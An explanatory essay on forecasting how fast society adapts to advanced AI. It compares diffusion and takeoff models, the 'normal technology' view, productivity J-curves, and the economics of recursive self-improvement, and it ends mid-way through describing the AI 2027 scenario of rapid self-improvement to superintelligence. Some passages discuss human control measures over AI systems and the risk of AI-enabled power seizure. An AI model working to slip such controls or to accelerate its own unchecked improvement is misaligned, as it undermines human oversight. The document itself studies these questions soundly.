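# Modelling how fast and how smoothly society adapts to advanced AI

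## What the models describe: capability, adoption and adaptation

Anyone who forecasts the social effects of artificial intelligence has to estimate how fast AI systems will improve and how fast economies, institutions and people will change in response. Most public debate is about how fast AI will improve. Yet two forecasters who agree on every date for AI progress can still disagree about how quickly societies adjust, so one may expect steady growth and a gradual reshuffling of jobs while the other expects mass unemployment and governments that cannot keep up. A model of societal adaptation puts both processes on one timeline. Some of these models are systems of equations, but many are scenarios or arguments in prose. Their makers use many of the same terms, often loosely, so part of their disagreement is about what the terms mean.

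### Three stages between a laboratory and a changed society

The prediction that AI of some kind will "arrive" by 2030 can mean that a laboratory will have built it, that businesses will be using it, or that the economy will look different because of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, keep these apart as three stages:

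- **Capability existence**: an AI system with a given ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Operational deployment**: organisations have built that ability into widely used products or working routines, but broad social effects have not yet appeared.
- **Societal transformation onset**: the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable at a significant scale.

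The review synthesizes other people's forecasts, and language models drafted most of its prose while the four researchers directed and checked the work. It is more useful for distinctions like this one than as evidence in its own right.

An imaginary case shows how years can separate the stages. Suppose that a developer builds a system that can draft a commercial lease as well as a competent solicitor. On the day it passes the developer's tests, nothing has changed for any landlord, tenant or lawyer. Even its competence is somewhat uncertain, since good marks on test contracts do not establish that it can cope with a client who leaves out half the facts. Suppose it then takes two years to produce a version that works with law firms' document systems and keeps clients' papers confidential, and to settle who pays when a clause is wrong. Legal fees still do not change, because the few firms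 using the system are too small a share of the market to affect prices, and their partners still pay juniors to check every line. Fees and junior hiring change only once many firms have altered how they staff and price the work, perhaps in year eight, and the change appears in official statistics later still.

A forecaster who named year zero and one who named year eight would both have been right. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues point out that in their field, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 does not necessarily disagree with an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045.

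*Adoption* is the decision of a person or organisation to use AI for real work, and *diffusion* is the spread of such decisions through an economy. Together they span the time between a working system and a changed society, which history suggests can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues warn against applying that figure to AI, since developers can distribute software almost instantly through the cloud and sufficiently capable systems might help with their own installation. They also cite ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months of its launch. That is adoption only in a thin sense, because asking a chatbot about a lease is a much smaller change than reorganising a firm's property department.

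A long lag before wide adoption does not always give society more time to prepare. An AI system that can break into computer networks may do damage while very few people have it, so security measures have to keep pace with capability. Policies on jobs and education can wait for observed economic effects, which leaves more time to monitor those effects and correct mistakes.

### The shape of diffusion

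Diffusion rarely runs in a straight line. A few users take up a new tool, others copy them, and the spread slows again when most of the people who could use it already do. The standard mathematical description of this S-shape is the logistic curve:

d(t) = D / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here d(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by time t, and D is the ceiling, the share that will ever adopt it. The midpoint t0 is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. The steepness k, measured per year, sets how quickly adoption rises, and exp is the exponential function. The curve is S-shaped because the formula implies a growth rate of k × d × (1 − d/D). Growth is slow early on, when there are few users for others to copy, and slow again near the ceiling, when few people who will ever adopt the technology have yet to do so.

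If 80 percent of law firms eventually use the lease-drafting system (D = 80), the midpoint falls ten years after launch (t0 = 10) and k = 0.5, then about 0.5 percent of firms use it at launch. The share is 6 percent after five years, 40 percent after ten, 74 percent after fifteen and 79 percent after twenty. At the midpoint, adoption rises by ten percentage points a year (kD/4). Going from a tenth of the ceiling to nine tenths takes 4.4/k years, or 8.8 years in this case. With k = 2, it would take 2.2 years, and adoption would rise by 40 points a year at the midpoint.

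Rapid growth from a small base gives some information about the steepness, k, but almost none about the ceiling, D. A technology with a ceiling of only 20 percent, the same steepness and a midpoint at 7.2 years would stay within half a percentage point of the first curve for four years, then level off at a quarter of its height.

The formula also holds D and k constant, but both may change in the case of AI. AI systems improve from year to year, which may raise the ceiling, and k may rise too if they can do some of the work of integrating themselves into a firm. The curve also tracks only the number of users, not how much they use the technology. It is a sensible baseline, but a modeller who sets its parameters from past technologies is assuming that AI will spread as they did.

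### AGI and the two meanings of "takeoff"

Many of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Sarma and colleagues define it primarily as AI that can do most economically valuable work, across a wide range of fields, at or above human level. This definition is based on performance, so a system could meet it without pursuing goals of its own and before the economy has changed. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is vague about which tasks qualify and how many make up "most".

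Forecasts depend heavily on small differences in wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", which is close to AGI, and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". Part of that 69-year gap may reflect an expectation that deployment takes time, but part is probably due to the wording, and the two are hard to separate.

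What happens around and after AGI goes by the name of *takeoff*, and the word has at least two meanings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his three cases: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom's model is a simple ratio:

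rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects effort to rise once AI reaches human level, first because AI attracts more money and interest, and later because the AI does most of the work itself. He calls the start of this later stage the crossover. After it, progress could speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power (*self-sustaining acceleration*). He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely. The summary finds this argument unconvincing. It places the weakest step before the crossover, in the assumption that extra effort will either produce explosive growth by itself or bring the crossover close.

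The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output now grows at roughly 3 percent a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 24 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year would require 100 percent. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would therefore mean an economy unlike any in history.

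The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* uses simple arithmetic to show how little warning a slow takeoff could give. Assume that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Four years before that jump began, AI output was about 1 percent of human output. The total nearly doubled over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling. This meets Christiano's condition, so the takeoff counts as slow. But annual growth over the whole five years, leaving human growth aside, is roughly 2, 7, 20, 50 and 100 percent, and most people would notice AI in the output figures only in the second or third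 year. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the economy would grow by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

Bostrom's takeoff and Christiano's can happen at different speeds, and writers cause much confusion when they switch between the two. Davidson (2023), in his *Takeoff speeds report*, calls them capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff and describes how either could be faster than the other. Capabilities might rise quickly while regulation, safety worries and other bottlenecks keep AI out of the economy, and if those bottlenecks eased over many decades, the impact would be slow. Or the delay before broad adoption might shrink as systems improve, and then the effects would grow faster than the capabilities. Physical limits tend to slow the impact. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output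 only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed. He also warns that economic figures lag, so dangerous capabilities may exist long before the figures reflect them.

Davidson's preferred measure falls somewhere between the two. The summary published by the foundation Open Philanthropy defines it as the time it takes to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The word "readily" makes the measure depend slightly on adoption, because a task counts only if organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year of making it a priority. The measure does not cover whether they actually would.

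### Speed and smoothness

Christiano's test is closer to a measure of how evenly growth accelerates than of how fast. Davidson restates it as the ratio between one doubling time of world output and the next, and calls a takeoff fast when a ratio reaches four or more and slow when the ratios stay at two or below. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 12, then 6, then 3, every ratio is two. If it instead doubles in 24 years three times in a row and then in 2 years, the last ratio is twelve. Output grows sixteenfold in both cases, but this takes 45 years on the even path and 74 on the abrupt one, so the faster transition is also the gentler. By comparison, Davidson's figures give ratios between about two and three for the four doublings between 1100 and 1913, and below two for every doubling since.

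*Smoothness* in the fuller sense covers how evenly change arrives and how little harm it does. A national average can hide both. Suppose AI takes over 40 percent of the work in insurance claims offices, where 8 percent of the staff leave each year anyway. If it takes over five percentage points a year, the change is complete in eight years, and the offices can manage it largely by not replacing people who leave. If the change takes twenty years but comes in four jumps of ten points, each within a few months of a new software release, the average pace is only two points a year, but every jump forces redundancies. Steady change can still do harm, since would-be claims handlers lose out in the eight-year case when the offices stop hiring. Speed also matters, because retraining a worker or passing a law takes time however regularly the changes arrive.

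### What every model has to assume

A model of how society adapts to advanced AI, whether in equations or in prose, requires four assumptions. The first is how capability grows. It might continue at its present rate, flatten, or become self-sustaining, as in the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), where AI systems take over AI research. The second is the adoption lag, which Narayanan and Kapoor put at decades in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and which others expect AI itself to shorten. The third is the speed of the social response. *Adaptation* means changes in skills, practices, rules and institutions that reduce the harm or raise the benefit from a given level of diffusion; *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on reducing harm. The *adaptation gap* is the difference between the adjustment that AI requires and the adjustment made so far, and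 *adaptive capacity* is the rate at which a society can close that gap. The fourth assumption, which modellers often leave unstated, is whether the response can weaken or go wrong. The gap may grow so large that courts, agencies or families respond less (*overwhelm*), or people may settle on a remedy that brings relief at first but leaves them less able to cope later (*maladaptation*). Assuming that the response always strengthens as the gap widens rules out both.

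## The slow-diffusion view: society has decades to adjust

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect decades to pass between advances in AI capability and their full effects on society. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the title does not mean that AI will be unimportant. They mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will spread as slowly and uncertainly as those of earlier general-purpose technologies. They use the phrase to describe present-day AI, to forecast its future and to recommend how to treat it. They offer the forecast as a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

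Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a breakthrough tomorrow would not count against their thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5, a model that disappointed many people, and tell these new supporters that they may have misunderstood the thesis.

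### Where the delays come from

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four processes: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Diffusion, the last stage, may require new laws and differently organised firms. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan revised the sequence to capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation. He places software engineering at early adoption, because programmers have AI coding agents and have learned better ways of working with them. Adaptation would change the industry itself. For example, companies might stop buying software and instead write it in-house to fit each team. Narayanan expects this stage to take decades and thinks it has not really started, even in software.

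Products can be slow to arrive because developers have to learn from the real world, where mistakes can have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic testing, which produced better data. This took more than two decades because each expansion had to be safe. Organisations also leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each sector, or even each firm.

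The delay can be even longer in highly consequential tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as criminal-risk and insurance scores. Most relied on decades-old techniques, and none used the methods behind modern language models. Complex models are hard to test in advance. A sepsis-prediction tool made by the health-software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a good sign of sepsis but comes too late to be useful.

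This is good evidence about formal decision systems, which a hospital or court has to approve, but weaker evidence about chatbots, which a doctor can use without asking anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their 2025 guide that most tasks are mundane even in risky professions. In one survey, a majority of American doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

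Habit is the main constraint on AI adoption in ordinary work. People need time to learn what a new tool is good for and to change their routines around it, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor measure hours of use as well as numbers of users. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect humans to remain in control. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and think people can limit an AI system's power however capable it becomes. A human need not approve every decision, because organisations can audit systems before use, monitor them, restrict their access to data and install circuit breakers that stop them when something goes wrong. As AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human work would consist of specifying what AI should do and checking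 that it has done it. Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will bring most of this about, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using. That argument works best where the firm that deploys the system also bears the losses from its failures. Their analysis does not cover military AI.

They tie this part of the view to the predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. The prediction about persuasion is difficult to test. By their standard, getting people to give money to charity would not settle it, because people often do that willingly.

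Narayanan has since offered software engineering as evidence. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), he points out that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides cognitive work into deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result, each about a third of the job. AI has shortened the second part, and engineers now spend the time saved on the other two, where someone has to choose the problem and take responsibility for the product. His interviewer, the political scientist Yascha Mounk, asked whether this merely reflects the current stage of the technology, since companies built around AI from the start might need far less human judgment. A few years of employment figures cannot rule that out, but they are evidence against the simpler forecast that engineers would become redundant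 once AI could write the code.

### Why factories had to be rebuilt

The historical case rests mostly on electrification, and on the economic historian Paul David's article *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

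In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, even if that did not suit the order of the work. The building had to be strong enough to hold the shafts, and the whole system turned even if only a few machines were in use. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept everything else, which saved little.

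The large gains came from putting a separate motor on each machine. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of production, in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one section without stopping the rest. Owners had to build a new factory or gut the old one to get these gains, and few would scrap a sound building for a technology that was still improving. Managers also had to learn by experiment how to run the new plants, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that workers gained more autonomy, which called for different hiring and training.

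When the gains came, in 1919–29, total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade. David found that the growth in electric motors statistically accounted for about half of this acceleration. This is a correlation, so it does not show that motors alone would have had the same effect.

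Narayanan argues in his 2026 keynote that a drop-in replacement for the steam engine failed, and that AI agents sold as drop-in replacements for workers may fail for the same reason. This lesson seems more useful than the forty-year figure, because part of the delay in electrification came from factory buildings that lasted for decades, and law firms and insurers have no overhead shafts to remove. Their job descriptions, fee structures and supervision rules assume that people do the work, but nobody knows whether these take as long to replace as a factory.

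One episode is also a weak basis for a forecast. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good precedent but would give equal weight to two others. Radical new technologies did not drive the great productivity boom after the Second World War, and the boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. Even after a long wait, the productivity gains from AI may still be smaller than those of the 1920s.

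### The productivity J-curve

A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to redesign its processes, train its staff and organise its data. This work is an investment, because it costs money upfront and pays off over years, but official statistics rarely record it as they would a new machine. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson built a theory on this mismeasurement in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021).

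A stripped-down example shows the consequence. Suppose that a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of product a year. In a given year, I of them work on reorganising the firm instead. K is the amount of reorganising work completed before that year began, and r is the yearly return on it. Then:

measured output = 100 − I + rK

Suppose ten workers spend two years reorganising the firm, the return is 20 percent (r = 0.2), and what they build does not depreciate.

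| Year | Workers reorganising (I) | Earlier work (K) | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 92 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 104 |

In year 1, measured productivity falls by 10 percent because the statistics count all 100 workers as input but only the products of 90 as output. The other ten workers are producing an asset that the statistics leave out. In year 3, measured productivity jumps by 13 percent as those ten go back to making products and the unrecorded asset adds four units. This overstates the firm's gain in efficiency, because part of the jump comes from ending the investment. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look roughly like a letter J.

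The effect can be large and long-lasting. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 percent above the official level if the statistics had included the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software.

The J-curve explains how a country can adopt a powerful technology and see no gain in its productivity figures for years. But it supports the slow-diffusion view only in part, because some of the delay exists only in the statistics, whereas the factories David studied really did take decades to change. Weak productivity figures could come from an economy that has barely begun to adapt or from one that is reorganising very quickly. The theory also doesn't specify how long the dip lasts, and it might be short if AI could do much of the reorganising.

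### Whether AI will spread like electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that deployment, or releasing a product, is not the same as diffusion, or people adopting it. This is their answer to the objection that AI companies only have to release software, whereas factory owners had to put up buildings. ChatGPT grew rapidly in its first two months, but its user numbers apparently only doubled over the following year, once the curious had tried it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. OpenAI then made ChatGPT switch models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. This episode is also evidence against slow diffusion, because a design change in a single release removed an obstacle that users had not overcome in a year.

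Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their minds about why AI seems to be spreading unusually fast. They used to attribute this impression to a cognitive bias, and now think it has a real cause. In the 1990s people came to the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper, connections faster and websites more numerous, so they had some practice before they used it much. Now everyone gets a new AI capability at once and has to decide immediately whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that this has made diffusion only slightly faster. Even so, these decisions, which are themselves part of adapting, now come up as fast as new software is released.

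A more serious challenge is that capable systems might remove the obstacles to their own use. The writer Scott Alexander makes this argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to begin within 2 to 10 years. It expects the resulting models to be so capable that present arguments about what AI cannot do will be irrelevant.

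Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the obstacles lie outside the technology, so better technical design cannot remove them. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although everyone can see the harm in failing to modernise it. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. By July 2026 Narayanan had moved this condition into the opening argument of his keynote, where he called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs. He still denied that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. An August 2026 essay in their list *At a glance* reports early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

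Both sides are probably right about different obstacles. Someone has to connect the lease-drafting system imagined earlier to a law firm's documents, test it on old cases and write new instructions for staff. A capable enough AI system could do most of that. Someone also has to decide who pays when a clause is wrong, and partners and clients have to trust the answer. Better software can inform those decisions, but people have to make them, sometimes through a court or a legislature. The more of the lag is technical work, the more AI could shorten it.

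For now, AI companies are sending people to do the technical work. Narayanan and Kapoor mention OpenAI engineers who help the machinery maker John Deere and individual farmers use OpenAI's models. According to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, Anthropic has launched a joint venture that places its engineers inside companies outside the technology industry. This shows that the obstacles are real and that developers have strong reasons to remove them.

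### What the two sides agree on

At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, the magazine Asterisk published the resulting joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Their co-authors were Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft.

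Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland that AI will behave as a normal technology until the arrival of strong AGI, which they define as systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, including learning and adapting to new situations, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect people mostly to move to another task when AI automates one. They all thought that AI could saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also thought it might still fail to book a flight on an ordinary website in 2029, and that strong AGI would probably not arrive before that year. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. High benchmark scores therefore fit both views, which differ on how much such scores reveal about real work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least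 the next 50 years.

They also agree on several policies. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to report on their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and governments to build enough expertise to follow the industry. They would not let current AI systems control critical infrastructure autonomously. They all regard a secret burst of self-improvement inside one company as dangerous, whether or not they expect it.

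The joint essay *Common Ground* helps answer another complaint about the slow-diffusion view, that nothing could refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor call their core thesis a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological: AI has effects when people deploy it, and many steps lie between a capability and its effects. That thesis alone doesn't imply that society has decades to adjust. The forecast of decades depends on the further claim that AI will pass through those steps about as slowly as electricity did, which could turn out to be false. In the essay, they say that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful".

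That is a real concession, but it is hard to use as a test because it could take until 2035 to resolve, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued elsewhere that people might not know whether AGI existed even after the fact. Earlier signs would be more useful. If hospitals and banks began handing consequential decisions to new systems within a year or two of release, or if firms reorganised around AI in three years instead of twenty, the forecast would be in serious doubt, whatever anyone called the technology.

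### Whether slow diffusion leads to successful adaptation

Even if the forecast is right about the speed of change, the change could still go badly. Summarising Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson wrote that new technologies have normally brought financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and a period of chaos before safety rules catch up, as in American meatpacking and coal mining. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the harsh conditions and inequality of the Industrial Revolution, and they expect AI to bring similar risks, including heavy job losses in particular occupations.

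Slow diffusion gives ordinary policy time to work. Narayanan told Persuasion that if the whole transformation took a year or two, retraining would be hopeless and governments could prepare only for mass joblessness. He thinks the normal tools can work if it takes decades, but admits that governments are slow to use them. With social media, well over a decade passed between the first large effects on society and a serious response.

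Suppose that AI eventually requires 100 units of adjustment and that a society can manage 3 a year. If the need builds up evenly over 25 years, it grows by 4 units a year and the adaptation gap peaks at 25. If the same need builds up over 5 years, the gap peaks at 85. Society finishes adjusting after about 33 years in both cases. Slower diffusion makes the peak gap much smaller, but only a higher adaptive capacity would let society finish sooner. This calculation assumes that capacity stays at 3 units a year however large the gap becomes.

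Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to increase that capacity by training workers, strengthening safety nets, opening up public data and building technical expertise. These measures are part of a general policy of *resilience*, which means preparing to limit harm from developments that nobody predicted. In their guide, they say they should have made it clearer that they recommend resilience for diffuse social harms as well as for catastrophes. For example, the harm that some chatbots have done to users' mental health surprised most observers, even though AI use was growing at what Narayanan and Kapoor consider an ordinary pace.

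Businesses also may not adopt AI in the order that would be easiest on society. Mint's columnist observes that a company can use AI to replace jobs or redesign work so that the same employees accomplish more. Replacement brings in revenue sooner but does more social damage, while redesign takes longer and preserves jobs. The J-curve gives a reason to expect companies to choose replacement, because the costs of redesign come first and the returns appear years later. In that case, some of the worst disruption could come early in a transition that takes decades.

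## The compressed-transition view: decades of change in a few years

Narayanan and Kapoor make one large exception to their forecast, which they think is more likely to fail if AI systems start to improve themselves. People who expect a compressed transition think this will probably happen, and soon. AI researchers do most of their work at computers, so AI could take over much of it without waiting for new factories or new laws. If that work produces AI systems that are better at research, progress speeds up again. Once AI can do most of what scientists and engineers do, other technologies develop faster too, including the software that ordinary firms need before they can use AI. Legislatures, courts and schools keep roughly their old pace, so society has years to make adjustments that used to take decades.

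Many economists accept the early steps of this argument but reject the later ones. The early steps are about AI research, for which there are now some rough calculations. The last step, from fast technology to fast social change, relies much more on judgment.

### A century of technology in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought examine how such speed would affect human decision-making. They start by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. The number of human researchers grows by a few percent a year, while the amount of research AI systems could do grows many times faster, because developers run more copies on more chips and each copy gets better. Once AI can do the work of human researchers, total research effort would therefore grow at closer to the AI rate. They think this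 could plausibly compress a century of technological progress into a decade, even though new ideas get harder to find and some experiments take a fixed amount of time.

They then ask the reader to imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had come by 1935. Political events also run ten times as fast, but people still think and argue at the normal speed. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis, which took thirteen days in 1962, is over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within a day, it would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

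Adapting is difficult partly because more decisions have to be made each year, and partly because good decisions take a minimum amount of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect several hard decisions to arrive close together, including how to control new weapons, how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, and what rights to give digital minds. They do not think people can leave all of these to wiser AI systems later. They favor preparing now because some choices, such as who controls the most capable systems, come early and are hard to reverse.

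The thought experiment assumes that society speeds up along with technology. A war at ten times the speed would need ten times as much steel and fuel each month, and the thought experiment doesn't explain where they would come from. AI might also help decision-makers, for example by giving a minister a month's worth of staff work in an afternoon, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to build such tools. But a parliamentary term or a child's schooling would last as long as it does now. The thought experiment is most useful for gauging the mismatch that would follow if technology did accelerate tenfold, and it leaves open whether that will happen.

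### When AI research feeds on itself

Whether decades of change could happen in a few years depends on how strong the feedback loop is between AI and AI research. Such loops are not unusual, since engineers have long used computers to design computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the loop has to be for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, is an economist at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems.

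Their central quantity is *algorithmic efficiency*, which measures how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given standard. If they need a third as much as they did a year ago, efficiency has tripled. Past gains in efficiency affect the pace of further gains in two ways. They usually make the next discovery harder, because researchers have already found the easy ones. They also make AI models more capable, which helps researchers find the next improvement.

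Economists measure such links with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one of its inputs rises by 1 percent. The total effect is:

total elasticity = s + c × m

Here s is the direct effect of past discoveries on the pace of new ones. The effect through AI models is the product of two elasticities, m and c. A 1 percent rise in efficiency raises capability by m percent, and a 1 percent rise in capability raises the pace of improvement by c percent. If the direct effect and the effect through AI models add up to more than one, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the pace of improvement by more than 1 percent, and the growth rate keeps rising on its own. If they add up to less than one, growth fades unless companies keep adding people and chips, as they have been doing.

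Suppose that efficiency has just doubled in 12 months and that companies stop adding people and chips. The next two doublings would take 14.8 and 18.2 months if the total elasticity is 0.7, or 10.4 and 9.1 months if it is 1.2. If the elasticity stayed at 1.2 indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years.

Nothing real can do that, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticities to fall at some point. They think temporary "growth spurts" are likely. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each accounting for half the computing cost, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Progress would be rapid for a while, then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

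In the model, the total could be below one even if AI did all the research without human help, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve. This result corrects the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

### Fifteen percent and nine percent

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three numbers:

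return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of the effort behind it. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and chips, so the calculation uses a return of 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The score rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and the calculation assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The condition is then 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, where x is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, so each point has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. One point is the difference between Anthropic's models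 Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

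Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and admit they have almost no direct evidence on how capability affects research effort. They think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Research also does not speed up as much as engineers do, because experiments need chips as well as people. Both points suggest the true figure is below 9 percent.

But 9 percent is an average over a period when coding tools improved greatly, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent return would be about 19 percent per point, above the threshold.

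The threshold is uncertain too. One of the estimates they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. That suggests research effort is now growing faster than the calibration assumes, which would raise the threshold. Small changes in poorly measured inputs can therefore reverse the result, and the companies hold most of the data needed to settle the question.

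The calibration also leaves out some larger forces. There is evidence that many algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs, so without more chips, automated researchers might find ideas that nobody can use. On the other hand, better models earn money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues exclude this economic loop because they expect it to work more slowly.

A compressed transition doesn't strictly require a self-sustaining loop. AI has improved quickly for years, even though the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself, because companies kept multiplying their inputs. They can't keep doing this forever, since power and capital will eventually run short. Without a stronger loop, the case for compression depends on AI becoming capable enough before then.

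### How government and the public respond in *AI 2027*

Cunningham and colleagues do not model how society reacts. The best-known attempt to imagine it is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Alexander and Romeo Dean. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its own models to speed up its research. By March 2027 it is running 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer, and its algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI. Overall progress is only twice as fast, because about half of it comes from adding computing power. The algorithmic speedup later reaches the hundreds and then the thousands, and superintelligence exists by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought the step from AI at the level of a research engineer to AI better than all humans at every task could happen up to five times slower or faster than this. It would then take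 between about ten weeks and five years, and even five years would be a compressed transition.

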